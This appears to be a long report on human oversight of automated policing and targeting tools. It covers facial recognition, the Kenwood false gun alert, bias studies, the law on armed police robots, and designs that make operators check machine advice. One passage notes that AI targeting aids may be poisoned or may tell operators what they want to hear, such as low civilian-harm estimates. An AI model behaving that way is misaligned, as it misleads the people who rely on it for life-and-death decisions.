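Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Metropolitan Police attacked the study's findings. The force preferred to compare false alerts with the number of faces scanned, which gives a far lower error rate. Both measures can be correct, but an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the error rate per alert, which also depends on how many wanted people walk past. The rate per face matters to a passer-by wondering how likely the police are to stop them by mistake.

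In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

The Metropolitan Police has since adopted a stricter cut-off of 0.64 with newer software. For the year to September 2025, it reported 962 arrests and just over 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. These are the force's own figures, but even if the true number of false alerts were several times higher, the technology would still be far more reliable than in 2019. An officer who presumes that an alert is right will now nearly always be correct, but a person who is wrongly flagged may find it harder to convince that officer of the mistake.

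### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software, which searches the school system's camera images for guns, flagged him.

Omnilert's staff looked at the image first and passed it on. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* quotes a company spokesperson as saying the image closely resembled a gun. The Baltimore Banner reported that the state's inspector general for education concluded the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag itself.

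The alert then went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the time as 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police officer who worked with them had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. Under the school system's protocol, the cancellation should have ended the response. Principals also receive alerts, but only "for awareness purposes".

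Kenwood's principal opened the alert on a phone, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone doing this could easily overlook the text message with the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

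Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local police precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The software had flagged only a possible gun, and three trained people had dismissed the alert. Nobody who passed the report on after 7:06 seems to have mentioned the cancellation.

Officers drew their guns, ordered the teenagers to the ground, and handcuffed and searched Allen. Body-camera footage described in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows them looking at the image together after the search. Several thought it looked more like a bag than a weapon. The police department said the officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

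The students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports their claim that the officers had the picture on the way to the school but did not look at it before drawing their guns. That would weaken the department's defence, because the picture was part of the information provided. The students also say that the principal overrode the cancellation, while the school system says the principal did not know about it. No court has decided these points. CBS News places the cancellation after the search, but the school system's timeline, Omnilert's statement and the students' complaint all place it before.

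### Fifteen people who could raise the alarm

The Kenwood case has the same flaw as the London phones. Three people had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but others could still start a police response on their own, and the cancellation did not prevent a phone call. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts and have them all use the same app, where they would see the same information.

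The principal also had little idea how likely an alert was to be right. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the complaint, this alert had a confidence rating of 90 percent. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required staff to notify the police. Other alerts may have had lower ratings, but anyone who read "90 percent" as a nine in ten chance of a gun was almost certainly badly misled.

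Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends every possible gun to human reviewers because the company considers missing a real one the worst mistake it could make. That policy is sensible for the software as long as a person removes the false alarms, but it also means that nobody should treat an unreviewed alert as a sighting of a gun. The principal might have learned this from in-person training, but the school system could not produce attendance records for the training it said it had given.

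### Mobile Fortify

American immigration officers use face recognition on people they have already stopped. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other parts of the Department of Homeland Security use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person and search government records for a match. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that officers have used it on suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters.

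If the app searched all 1.2 billion images, and an unrelated face had a one in a million chance of scoring above the cut-off, each search would produce about 1,200 false matches. The app may search fewer images or use a much stricter cut-off, but a huge database makes it more likely the best match is a stranger. *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, an article reposted by beSpacific, points out that the app cannot verify identity, although the department presents it as a way to identify people. Like the mug-shot search in St. Louis, it can only suggest candidates.

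Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told the committee they considered a face match a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, and that an officer could disregard evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. Police department policies, by contrast, require detectives to look for evidence beyond the match.

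According to Vanderbilt Law School, the department says that "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" govern access to the app's data and how long the government keeps it. These assurances don't cover what an officer should do when the app and the person's documents give different names. According to an internal document, people cannot decline a scan and the government will store the images for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, led a coalition that called on ICE to stop using the app in the field.

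Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that ICE had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times. In Oregon, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in a case about warrantless immigration arrests. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that, according to sworn testimony in that case, officers used a map-based app called Elite to choose where to operate, and that a face-recognition tool also contributed to arrests on the street. An officer who expects to find undocumented immigrants in a neighbourhood may be less likely to question a match that fits that expectation.

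### The Dutch experiment

Officers in these cases seem to have trusted machines too readily, but an experiment with Dutch police led to a different conclusion. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (*Just like I thought*, 2023) presented 124 officers with up to three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, one of which a mock AI system recommended.

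The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place most would choose. Cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars, so officers would expect them to head for the motorway. The system randomly recommended either the place officers expected or the other one, with or without a short explanation.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the officers' average trust in unexplained recommendations was 5.26 when they matched the usual police view and 4.73 when they did not. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already thinks, and less prone to automation bias than many people fear.

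The first half of this conclusion is reasonable, though the effect was modest. Officers rated even recommendations that went against the usual view above the middle of the trust scale, so they did not distrust them. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the system by about 27 percent. If agreement with the usual view affected officers' choices only through trust, it would have raised those odds by only about 10 percent.

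The evidence against automation bias is weaker. The study included a group of officers who received no recommendation, but the researchers left this group out of the analysis because it did not fit their hypotheses. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an officer who chose the motorway had followed the system or would have gone there anyway. The study also measured officers' trust and choices but not whether they picked the better place, so it does not show that they corrected the system's mistakes.

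A later study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), compared how retired police officers and members of the public used a system for predicting crime. Explanations that combined text and pictures made the retired officers trust the system more but did not lead to better decisions. No type of explanation brought participants' trust closer to the level the system warranted. Like the Dutch officers, these participants were working on a screen, with no suspect about to escape.

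### Discretion and selective trust

Police officers have a lot of discretion because general rules rarely fit the situation in front of them. A law may allow a stop on reasonable suspicion, for instance, but an officer has to decide whether this person, on this street, is suspicious. Officers usually decide without a supervisor present and learn to rely on experience.

An officer who works this way will probably treat software as another informant. A tip that fits the officer's theory seems to confirm it, while one that doesn't is easy to ignore, and the officer seldom has to explain why they ignored it. Ignoring tips can protect the public when the software makes a strange mistake, such as matching a man with a much older woman. London officers learned to reject such alerts.

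An officer's own judgment gives no protection when the officer and the software make the same mistake. Selten and colleagues particularly worry about this because software trained on past police decisions can reproduce the prejudices of the officers who made them. If someone removes the bias from a program, officers may also ignore the corrected advice because it no longer matches their own judgment.

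Selective trust also helps to explain why the Dutch officers looked sceptical and the London officers did not. In the experiment, a recommendation could contradict an officer's idea of where robbers go. In Romford, officers had come to catch wanted people, so an alert matched what they expected, and the control room's "no" was the unwelcome advice. The St. Louis detectives, who had gone months without a suspect, kept the software's suggestion and discounted a witness who first pointed to somebody else.

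### The case for acting quickly

Police have good reasons to act on a live alert before they are certain, because a wanted person may be out of sight within seconds, while an identity check on the wrong person can be over in minutes. During one Soho trial, an officer ran from the van to stop a man while a colleague was concluding that the age difference made a match unlikely. The man was wanted, and he was the only correct match of the day. The officers might have lost him if they had finished the discussion first.

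The argument is stronger for guns, because an attacker in a school can kill many people in a few minutes. Police may therefore reasonably respond to a report that is probably false. A county councillor who examined the Kenwood incident with the school system and the police said they had shown him cases in which Omnilert's information helped prevent bad outcomes. Officers who hear that someone has a weapon also have to think about their own safety.

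Officers can respond quickly without using force quickly. Fussey and Murray note that London officers could have kept a person in view while the control room decided, and the officers at Kenwood could perhaps have looked at the picture on the way. Mistakes also do more harm than people arguing for speed tend to assume. A man who shows his identity card and walks on loses a few minutes, but Allen faced drawn guns and is now in therapy.

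Lack of time also does not explain all of these mistakes. The principal at Kenwood contacted the resource officer 11 minutes after the cancellation, which left enough time to call the safety office first. The St. Louis detectives arrested Gatlin eight months after the attack.

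## Armed police robots and the law on police force

The officers who searched Taki Allen outside his school drew their guns because somebody had reported a weapon. Even if he had been holding a gun, they could not lawfully have shot him merely for having it. Police officers may use force only against someone who is resisting, fleeing or threatening somebody, and the force must be proportionate to the threat. The law of armed conflict, by contrast, lets soldiers attack members of the enemy's forces because they belong to those forces, so a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep.

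The main human rights standard is a set of non-binding principles that a UN congress adopted in 1990. Under these principles, police may fire at people only to stop grave dangers, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". An officer who has time to use milder means must therefore try them first.

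### The American tests

*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot a 15-year-old burglar climbing a fence to escape, although the officer was fairly sure the boy was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They must also give a warning where feasible.

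*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the analysis to all force during a stop or arrest. Courts ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They weigh the seriousness of the crime, whether the person was an immediate threat to anyone, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned a traffic stop near Houston over unpaid tolls. When the driver, Ashtian Barnes, began to pull away, Officer Roberto Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts had considered only the two seconds before the first shot, when Felix was clinging to a moving car. The justices unanimously rejected this approach and told courts to look at everything relevant that led up to the shooting. They did not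 decide whether an officer's part in creating the danger counts against him.

None of these cases makes lethal force a last resort in the way the UN principles do. Federal courts have generally held that an officer may choose any reasonable option, even if a less harmful one is available. States can set stricter limits, and since 2020 California has allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary to defend human life.

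### Britain

In England and Wales, the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows anyone, including police, to use force that is reasonable in the circumstances to prevent a crime or make an arrest. A criminal court judges the force on the facts as the officer honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was unreasonable, so the test is more generous to the officer than the one in *Graham*.

But Britain is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits the state to kill only when the force is "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as defending someone from violence. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to the planning of an operation as well as to the shooting. British soldiers in Gibraltar had killed three members of the IRA who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The suspects were carrying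 no weapons or detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers' honest belief justified firing, but found by ten votes to nine that the authorities had violated the right to life in how they planned and controlled the operation.

This approach suits remote weapons because a robot's operator may know only what they see on camera and hear over the radio, and someone else may have decided hours earlier what the robot should carry.

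### When no officer is in danger

Police usually justify a shooting by saying that the officer or a colleague was in danger. If a robot confronts a man with a knife, the knife endangers the robot instead of an officer. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) puts the cost of one of the department's heavy robots at about $268,000, but neither *Garner* nor the UN principles allow police to kill someone to save equipment. On this argument, replacing the officer with a machine removes the usual ground for shooting.

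The threshold formula gives the same result. Suppose a wrong killing is four times as bad as wrongly holding back when an officer's life is at stake. The operator then needs to be 80 percent sure that the person is a deadly threat. If sending a robot cuts the harm from wrongly holding back to a tenth, the threshold rises to about 98 percent.

But other people may still be in danger. The American legal tests cover threats to the officer or to others, and a robot in the corridor does not protect a hostage in the room. A gunman at a window can also shoot people in the street or the officers surrounding the building. In such cases, holding back is as dangerous as it would be without a robot, and an armed robot might be the quickest way to save someone.

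This reply is convincing when there are hostages, but much less so when a man has barricaded himself in alone. He is a danger mainly to whoever goes in after him, and police with a robot can postpone going in, so they would need to explain why they could not keep waiting.

American courts would also have to adapt the idea of an officer "on the scene" to an operator watching a screen. They would probably ask what a reasonable operator would have concluded from the picture. *Barnes* should help, since it lets courts consider how much time the police had and why they sent an armed machine at all. The justices left open whether courts should also consider the part police played in creating the danger, and that question may matter more. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against armed police robots, asks what would happen if a gunman fired at a small drone while people were fleeing behind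 it. The police would then have drawn the shots towards those people, and might cite the same shots as a reason to kill the gunman.

### Dallas, July 2016

On the night of July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers during a protest march in Dallas. Police cornered him on the second floor of a community college and negotiated with him by telephone for several hours, as DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reports. They then sent in a remote-controlled robot carrying a pound of C4 and detonated the explosive near him, which was the first time an American police department had killed someone with a robot.

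The police chief, David Brown, said that after the talks broke down he decided on the robot because Johnson was still a danger to officers, according to KFYO, a Texas radio station. Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016) adds that he thought any attempt to arrest or shoot Johnson would be too dangerous.

Brown seems to have been improvising. It is unclear what the department's rules said about robots at the time, but nobody had used one this way before, so any general rule on deadly force would have been written with guns in mind. The robot was a bomb-disposal machine, and an order on bomb disposal is unlikely to have covered using it to deliver a bomb.

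The killing would very probably pass the American tests, since Johnson had just murdered five people and told negotiators that he wanted to kill more. It is harder to say whether it was strictly unavoidable. Brown mostly cited danger to officers, which the police could have reduced by keeping their distance. But Johnson had also falsely claimed to have planted bombs in the city. The police could not know the claim was false, and if they believed it, they had reason to fear that waiting would endanger people elsewhere. Killing him would have prevented him from setting off a bomb himself, but it would not have stopped a timer, and he could no longer have told the police where the bombs were.

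In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. A grand jury only decides whether to bring charges, so its decision does not explain what the law requires. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that ballistic reports, transcripts of the negotiations and other evidence remained secret. Other police departments therefore could not learn much from Dallas about how close Johnson was to surrendering or what other options the police had considered.

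### San Francisco, 2022

AB 481, a 2021 California law, requires police departments to get their local elected government's approval for a policy on their military-style equipment. San Francisco's police had 17 ground robots, 12 of them working, and had never used one to attack anybody. According to Mission Local (2022), the police department's first draft of the policy did not mention lethal force by robots. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing the draft, added a rule that robots "shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person."

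The police crossed this out and wrote instead that robots "will only be used as a deadly force option" when the risk of death to the public or officers is imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". Peskin accepted the change because the department had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

The wording is clumsy, since a risk cannot outweigh an option. Presumably, the danger had to be too great for any milder option. The wording also made danger to officers a sufficient reason to use force and did not require police to consider whether the robot had already removed that danger.

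On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. The police then said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that they had no armed robots and no plans to fit any with guns. In extreme cases, a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a building and "incapacitate or disorient" a violent person inside. Only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise potentially deadly force by robot.

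San Francisco laws need two votes, and protests grew before the second. On December 6 the supervisors banned lethal force by robots and sent the question back to committee. Fortune (2022) reported the vote as unanimous, but ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* says it was eight to three after five supervisors changed sides. That count is consistent with the first vote, in which three supervisors were opposed.

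The policy that took effect in January 2023 contains the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." This is narrower than Peskin's original sentence, which ruled out all force. The police had classed their explosive charge as an intermediate force option unless it caused serious injury or death. So a commander who sent in a charge meant only to stun could argue that he had not chosen deadly force, and nobody could check the classification until after the explosion. The ban makes such an operation less likely, but Peskin's sentence would have left less room for this argument.

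Other Californian cities faced the same choice. Oakland's police acknowledged that in an emergency they could load live rounds into a device that normally uses a blank shotgun shell and water to disable bombs. They dropped their proposal for lethal robots in October 2022 but said they hoped to return to it. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, who was following the new policies statewide, told Mission Local that she understood most did not mention robots. Officers in those places would have only the general rules on force to guide them, roughly as Brown did in 2016.

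### State and city rules in 2026

American law on armed police drones varies by state. Seven states, including Maine, Virginia and Wisconsin, had barred police from using them by 2017, according to CBS News figures cited in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*, and Florida followed later that year. Ohio followed in 2026 with a ban on police drones carrying lethal weapons, which was to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it, McGowan reports in *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions*. A ban limited to lethal weapons would not cover stun guns or pepper spray.

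California's legislature went further and passed a bill against weaponised robots that deliberately gave police no exemption, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 (Police Magazine, *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones*). Some bills elsewhere mainly target civilians. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a Massachusetts proposal that exempted police bomb squads and one in Montana that would also have applied to police.

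Guariglia (2026), an analyst at EFF, writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many Americans are realising that "there are no laws protecting them" from armed police drones and robots. This is too sweeping, given the state bans, but it is a fair warning about places that have no law more specific than the general law on police force. Federal aviation rules also prohibit flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon". Guariglia has said he does not see how arming police drones could be legal under that rule, but he expects regulators to relax their restrictions, as they have with the rule that pilots must keep a drone in sight.

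New Orleans banned weapons on police drones in 2024. In June 2026 a new version of the drone manual appeared on the police website that let the superintendent approve weapons in writing. It was online around the time the city council voted four to three to pay for more drones. Two months before the vote, a police captain had assured the council that no police drones were armed. The ban was back by July 1, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. The police said that the permissive version was only a draft and that they would not arm drones. Still, an officer who read the manual in the last week of June could have believed that weapons were allowed with the superintendent's written approval.

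Manufacturers also set their own limits. Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its products. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming them. He was answering a question about soldiers, so his remarks do not prove that Skydio would help police arm drones, but they make its 2020 promise a poor substitute for a law.

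### Drones that stun or spray

Companies have mostly promoted weapons meant to stop people without killing them. In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed a remote-controlled drone with a stun gun to stop school shootings, then paused the project after a public backlash. EFF reports that another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026. Its drones are designed to distract an attacker, crash into him or shoot an irritant at him. AllK12's *Schools Are Getting Pepper-Spraying Drones to Combat Active Shooters* (2026) gives their ramming speed as 60 miles per hour and lists Colorado as a third state with trials.

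The legal case for such a drone is strongest during a shooting, when pupils are in danger and a person may need minutes to reach the attacker. It is weaker when a shooting has been reported but not confirmed. A false alarm like the one at Kenwood could send the drone at a teenager holding a snack, and a drone that hits someone at 60 miles per hour can do serious harm however it is classified.

In April 2026, Senator Jim Justice introduced a bill in Congress for a federal trial of police drones with non-lethal devices, for emergencies such as shootings and hostage-takings (Office of Senator Jim Justice, 2026). According to Bill Sponsor's summary, *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026), the bill prohibits "armed drones" but requires the drones in the trial to carry "nonlethal weapons", so it evidently does not count a drone with pepper spray as armed. EFF wants bans to cover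 nonlethal weapons too, partly because police could come to use them in much less serious situations.

### Remote control and scarce evidence

Nearly all of this equipment is remotely controlled. Police operated the Dallas robot from a distance, and San Francisco's policy describes its whole ground fleet as remotely piloted. These machines are therefore not semi-autonomous weapons. A remote-controlled robot does not attack if its operator hesitates, so there is usually no preset that could make hesitation lead to force.

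Police drone flights are becoming more automated. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the federal waivers needed to automate drone operations and send drones to emergency calls, according to EFF figures in TechSpot. Flying to an address automatically is very different from choosing whom to hurt there, but camera drones that can follow a selected person by themselves have been on sale for years. A drone that also fired a stun gun at that person would come close to being a semi-autonomous weapon.

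There is very little evidence from the field. Dallas appears to be the only case in which American police have killed someone with a robot. In 2025, the San Francisco Police Department deployed only its small throwable robots, seven times, and reported no injuries or complaints. AllK12 noted in July 2026 that nobody had used the school drones in a real shooting, and EFF points out that the online demonstrations mostly show drones hitting stationary mannequins.

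In June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County used a piloted drone with a strong magnet to pull a knife out of the hand of a man hiding in a garage, which let them disarm him from a distance. *Robot Police Officers* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the sheriff's account of a video of the incident. This is a single success that the sheriff's office chose to publicise, so it is little evidence of how often the method works.

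Researchers also do not know whether distance makes officers more or less willing to use force. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, warns that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. But an operator who is not afraid of being shot might equally wait longer and talk more. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar incidents with and without an armed robot, but so far almost no police incidents have involved one.

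## Measures that change what operators do in doubt

Armed police robots are too rare for researchers to learn much from real incidents, but a related experiment used ordinary pistols. In *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*, Taylor (2021) tested whether the position in which officers hold a gun affects how often they shoot by mistake. He gave 313 serving officers a laser pistol and put them in front of a simulator screen. A dispatcher told them that a suspected trespasser appeared to be holding a gun. A man then appeared with his hands in his pockets, and six seconds later he quickly pulled out either a gun or a mobile phone.

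Taylor randomly assigned the officers to start with their pistol aimed at the man, held at chest height or held at navel height. When the man produced a phone, 64 percent of the officers who started aiming shot him, compared with 30 percent of those who started at navel height, according to Wyoming Public Media (2020). Remsberg reports in *Study: Muzzle position can have major impact on shooting decisions* that the rate at chest height was over 50 percent. When the man produced a gun, every officer fired. Those who started at navel height took 0.62 seconds to fire, 0.11 seconds longer than those who started aiming.

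Holding the pistol low resembles a "do not engage" preset because both add a step before firing. Taylor suggests that the extra moment may help officers recognise the object, but also that raised arms may block their view of it. If the result is mainly due to the blocked view, it won't carry over to a weapons console. The experiment used only one scenario, and Taylor advised police departments not to restrict muzzle positions until researchers know more.

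Approval mode is the closest equivalent on a console. Targeting software could use a similar preset by marking every nomination "not verified" by default and requiring the operator to enter a piece of evidence to change it. The case for this is inferred from the pistol experiment and civilian research on presets.

### Answering before the machine does

Designers can also have operators enter their own judgment before the screen shows the software's. Kahn and colleagues required this of everyone in their experiment with cadets, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps.

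The best controlled test of such measures used a nutrition task. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, depending on their group, had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they are meant to make people think before they accept advice.

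| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs, combined | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped people catch the AI's mistakes but did not make them more accurate overall. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent on the questions the AI got right. Catching more bad advice is worth rejecting more good advice if a wrong strike is four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, but not if the two mistakes are equally bad. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them.

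Participants also tended to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted more. A unit that asks operators which screen they prefer may therefore choose the wrong one. But too much friction can increase mental load and worsen performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Answering first can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants solved puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 percent, even after the researchers adjusted for who was right. An analyst who had already recorded "naval base, very sure" might be slower to accept a warning that the file was out of date.

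### Showing the evidence against a label

After the Stark and Vincennes disasters, the US Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress. One result was a display window that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a radar track. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes the studies behind a later version of this window. In those studies, experienced Navy personnel first formed an idea of what kind of aircraft they were looking at, then compared the data with that idea. They gave most weight to six signs, including where the aircraft had come from, its IFF reply and its altitude.

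The researchers found no evidence that these people dropped their first idea when the data contradicted it. In about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data, these people explained the data in a way that fit their idea. A window that listed "climbing" as evidence against an attacking F-14 might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, because the officer advising the captain had not checked the altitude himself. However, operators can explain away listed evidence just as they can explain away a number.

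Liebhaber and Feher also tested a program that rates how threatening a track is. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people. The program therefore rates threats similarly to an experienced crew, but it would also repeat any mistakes that such crews share. Liebhaber and Feher recommend displaying the rating as high, medium or low, because air-defence officers thought numbers looked falsely precise. Words can also mislead unless somebody defines them, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility".

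A simpler option is to show the software's second-best answer beside its best one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test of this on 122 low-confidence questions, none of them military. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This gap did not appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. For a question about a building, the parts might be "How old is the newest image?" and "Is there a wall between this building and the base?"

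### Limiting approvals per hour

If each reviewer may approve at most six targets an hour, each approval can take ten minutes on average. The case for such a cap rests mostly on this calculation, because the 30-second wait in the meal experiment is only loosely similar to a cap.

A cap on hourly approvals doesn't make reviewers spend longer on each target. Under a cap of six an hour, the Israeli officer who checked a name for 20 seconds could have approved six in two minutes and waited for the next hour. A commander who wants more targets can also add reviewers. A cap also delays strikes on real targets, which matters a lot when the target is about to move, as a rocket launcher might be. It probably works best for fixed targets, such as bunkers, and together with a list of what the reviewer must check.

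### Practising with a machine that is wrong

Seeing a machine fail during training seems to make operators check it more carefully than being told it can fail. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some students saw the aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

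People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the pictures baggage screeners see.

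A targeting cell could plant mistakes in the same way, for example by labelling a school as a barracks in an exercise. It is an inference that this would reduce mistaken strikes. Rarity mainly changes how readily people report seeing a target, not how well they can see it, so planted errors may also make operators reject more correct nominations. Planting errors in a live queue would be dangerous because somebody might strike a planted target, and operators might assume that a strange nomination is only a test.

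Giving people feedback on their own accuracy also has some experimental support. In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people detailed feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Most of the improvement came after the first round, and it carried over to some other tasks but not all. To give operators this kind of feedback, a military needs cases with known answers, which it can take from exercises and old investigations but not from strikes that nobody has investigated.

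Teaching operators about a system's limits helps with only some mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000 that training on automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice from the system) but not errors of omission (missing problems the system didn't flag). This limitation is serious because some of the staff who prepared the target list for Iran apparently expected the software to warn them about old data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want operators, commanders and technicians to learn how such systems fail. A general warning not to trust the machine would not prepare them for some of the failures the paper lists, including deliberate tampering with training data and a tendency to give operators the answers they want, such as low estimates of civilian harm.

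### A written rule for missing information

Many of the hard cases in earlier sections arose because the operator lacked a fact and no order covered what to do without it. A unit can write a rule for this, such as "If nobody has seen an image of this building from the past 30 days, hold and refer to the duty intelligence officer." The rule gives the operator a fact to check, an action to take and a person to call. Following it properly might well have revealed the school in Minab.

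The rule also needs to specify what happens if the superior doesn't answer in time. On the invented warship, the crew has 40 seconds to launch an interceptor. If the rule only requires operators to refer the decision to a superior, and the superior is still reading the screen when time runs out, the preset determines the outcome after all.

Studies of surgical checklists suggest that such rules may have limited effect. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after eight hospitals adopted a safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths across 101 hospitals in Ontario, although the hospitals reported using checklists in nearly every operation. Both studies compared outcomes before and after adoption, so other changes could have affected the results. A team can also complete a checklist without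 stopping to think.

### Second reviewers and named officers

Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily reduce errors. In their 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone and found both equally likely to make automation errors. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they can't see the first reviewer's verdict, have different evidence and can stop the strike. Adding this review doubles the labour or halves the time per target.

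A unit can also name one officer who must approve any change to the software's cut-off score. In the invented example of a million adults, that officer would have had to tell reviewers that the list's accuracy had fallen from 94 percent to 71 percent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly propose making one person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets.

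Another 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick partly supports this. Participants made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But if a named officer can't refuse a lower cut-off, naming them only gives others someone convenient to blame.

### Logs and random audits

A log of overrides records when an operator rejected the software's advice and why. Over time it can show whether the operator or the software was usually right. But if only a rejection requires a written reason, approving becomes easier, especially at the end of a long shift. The unit should therefore ask for a written reason for approvals too.

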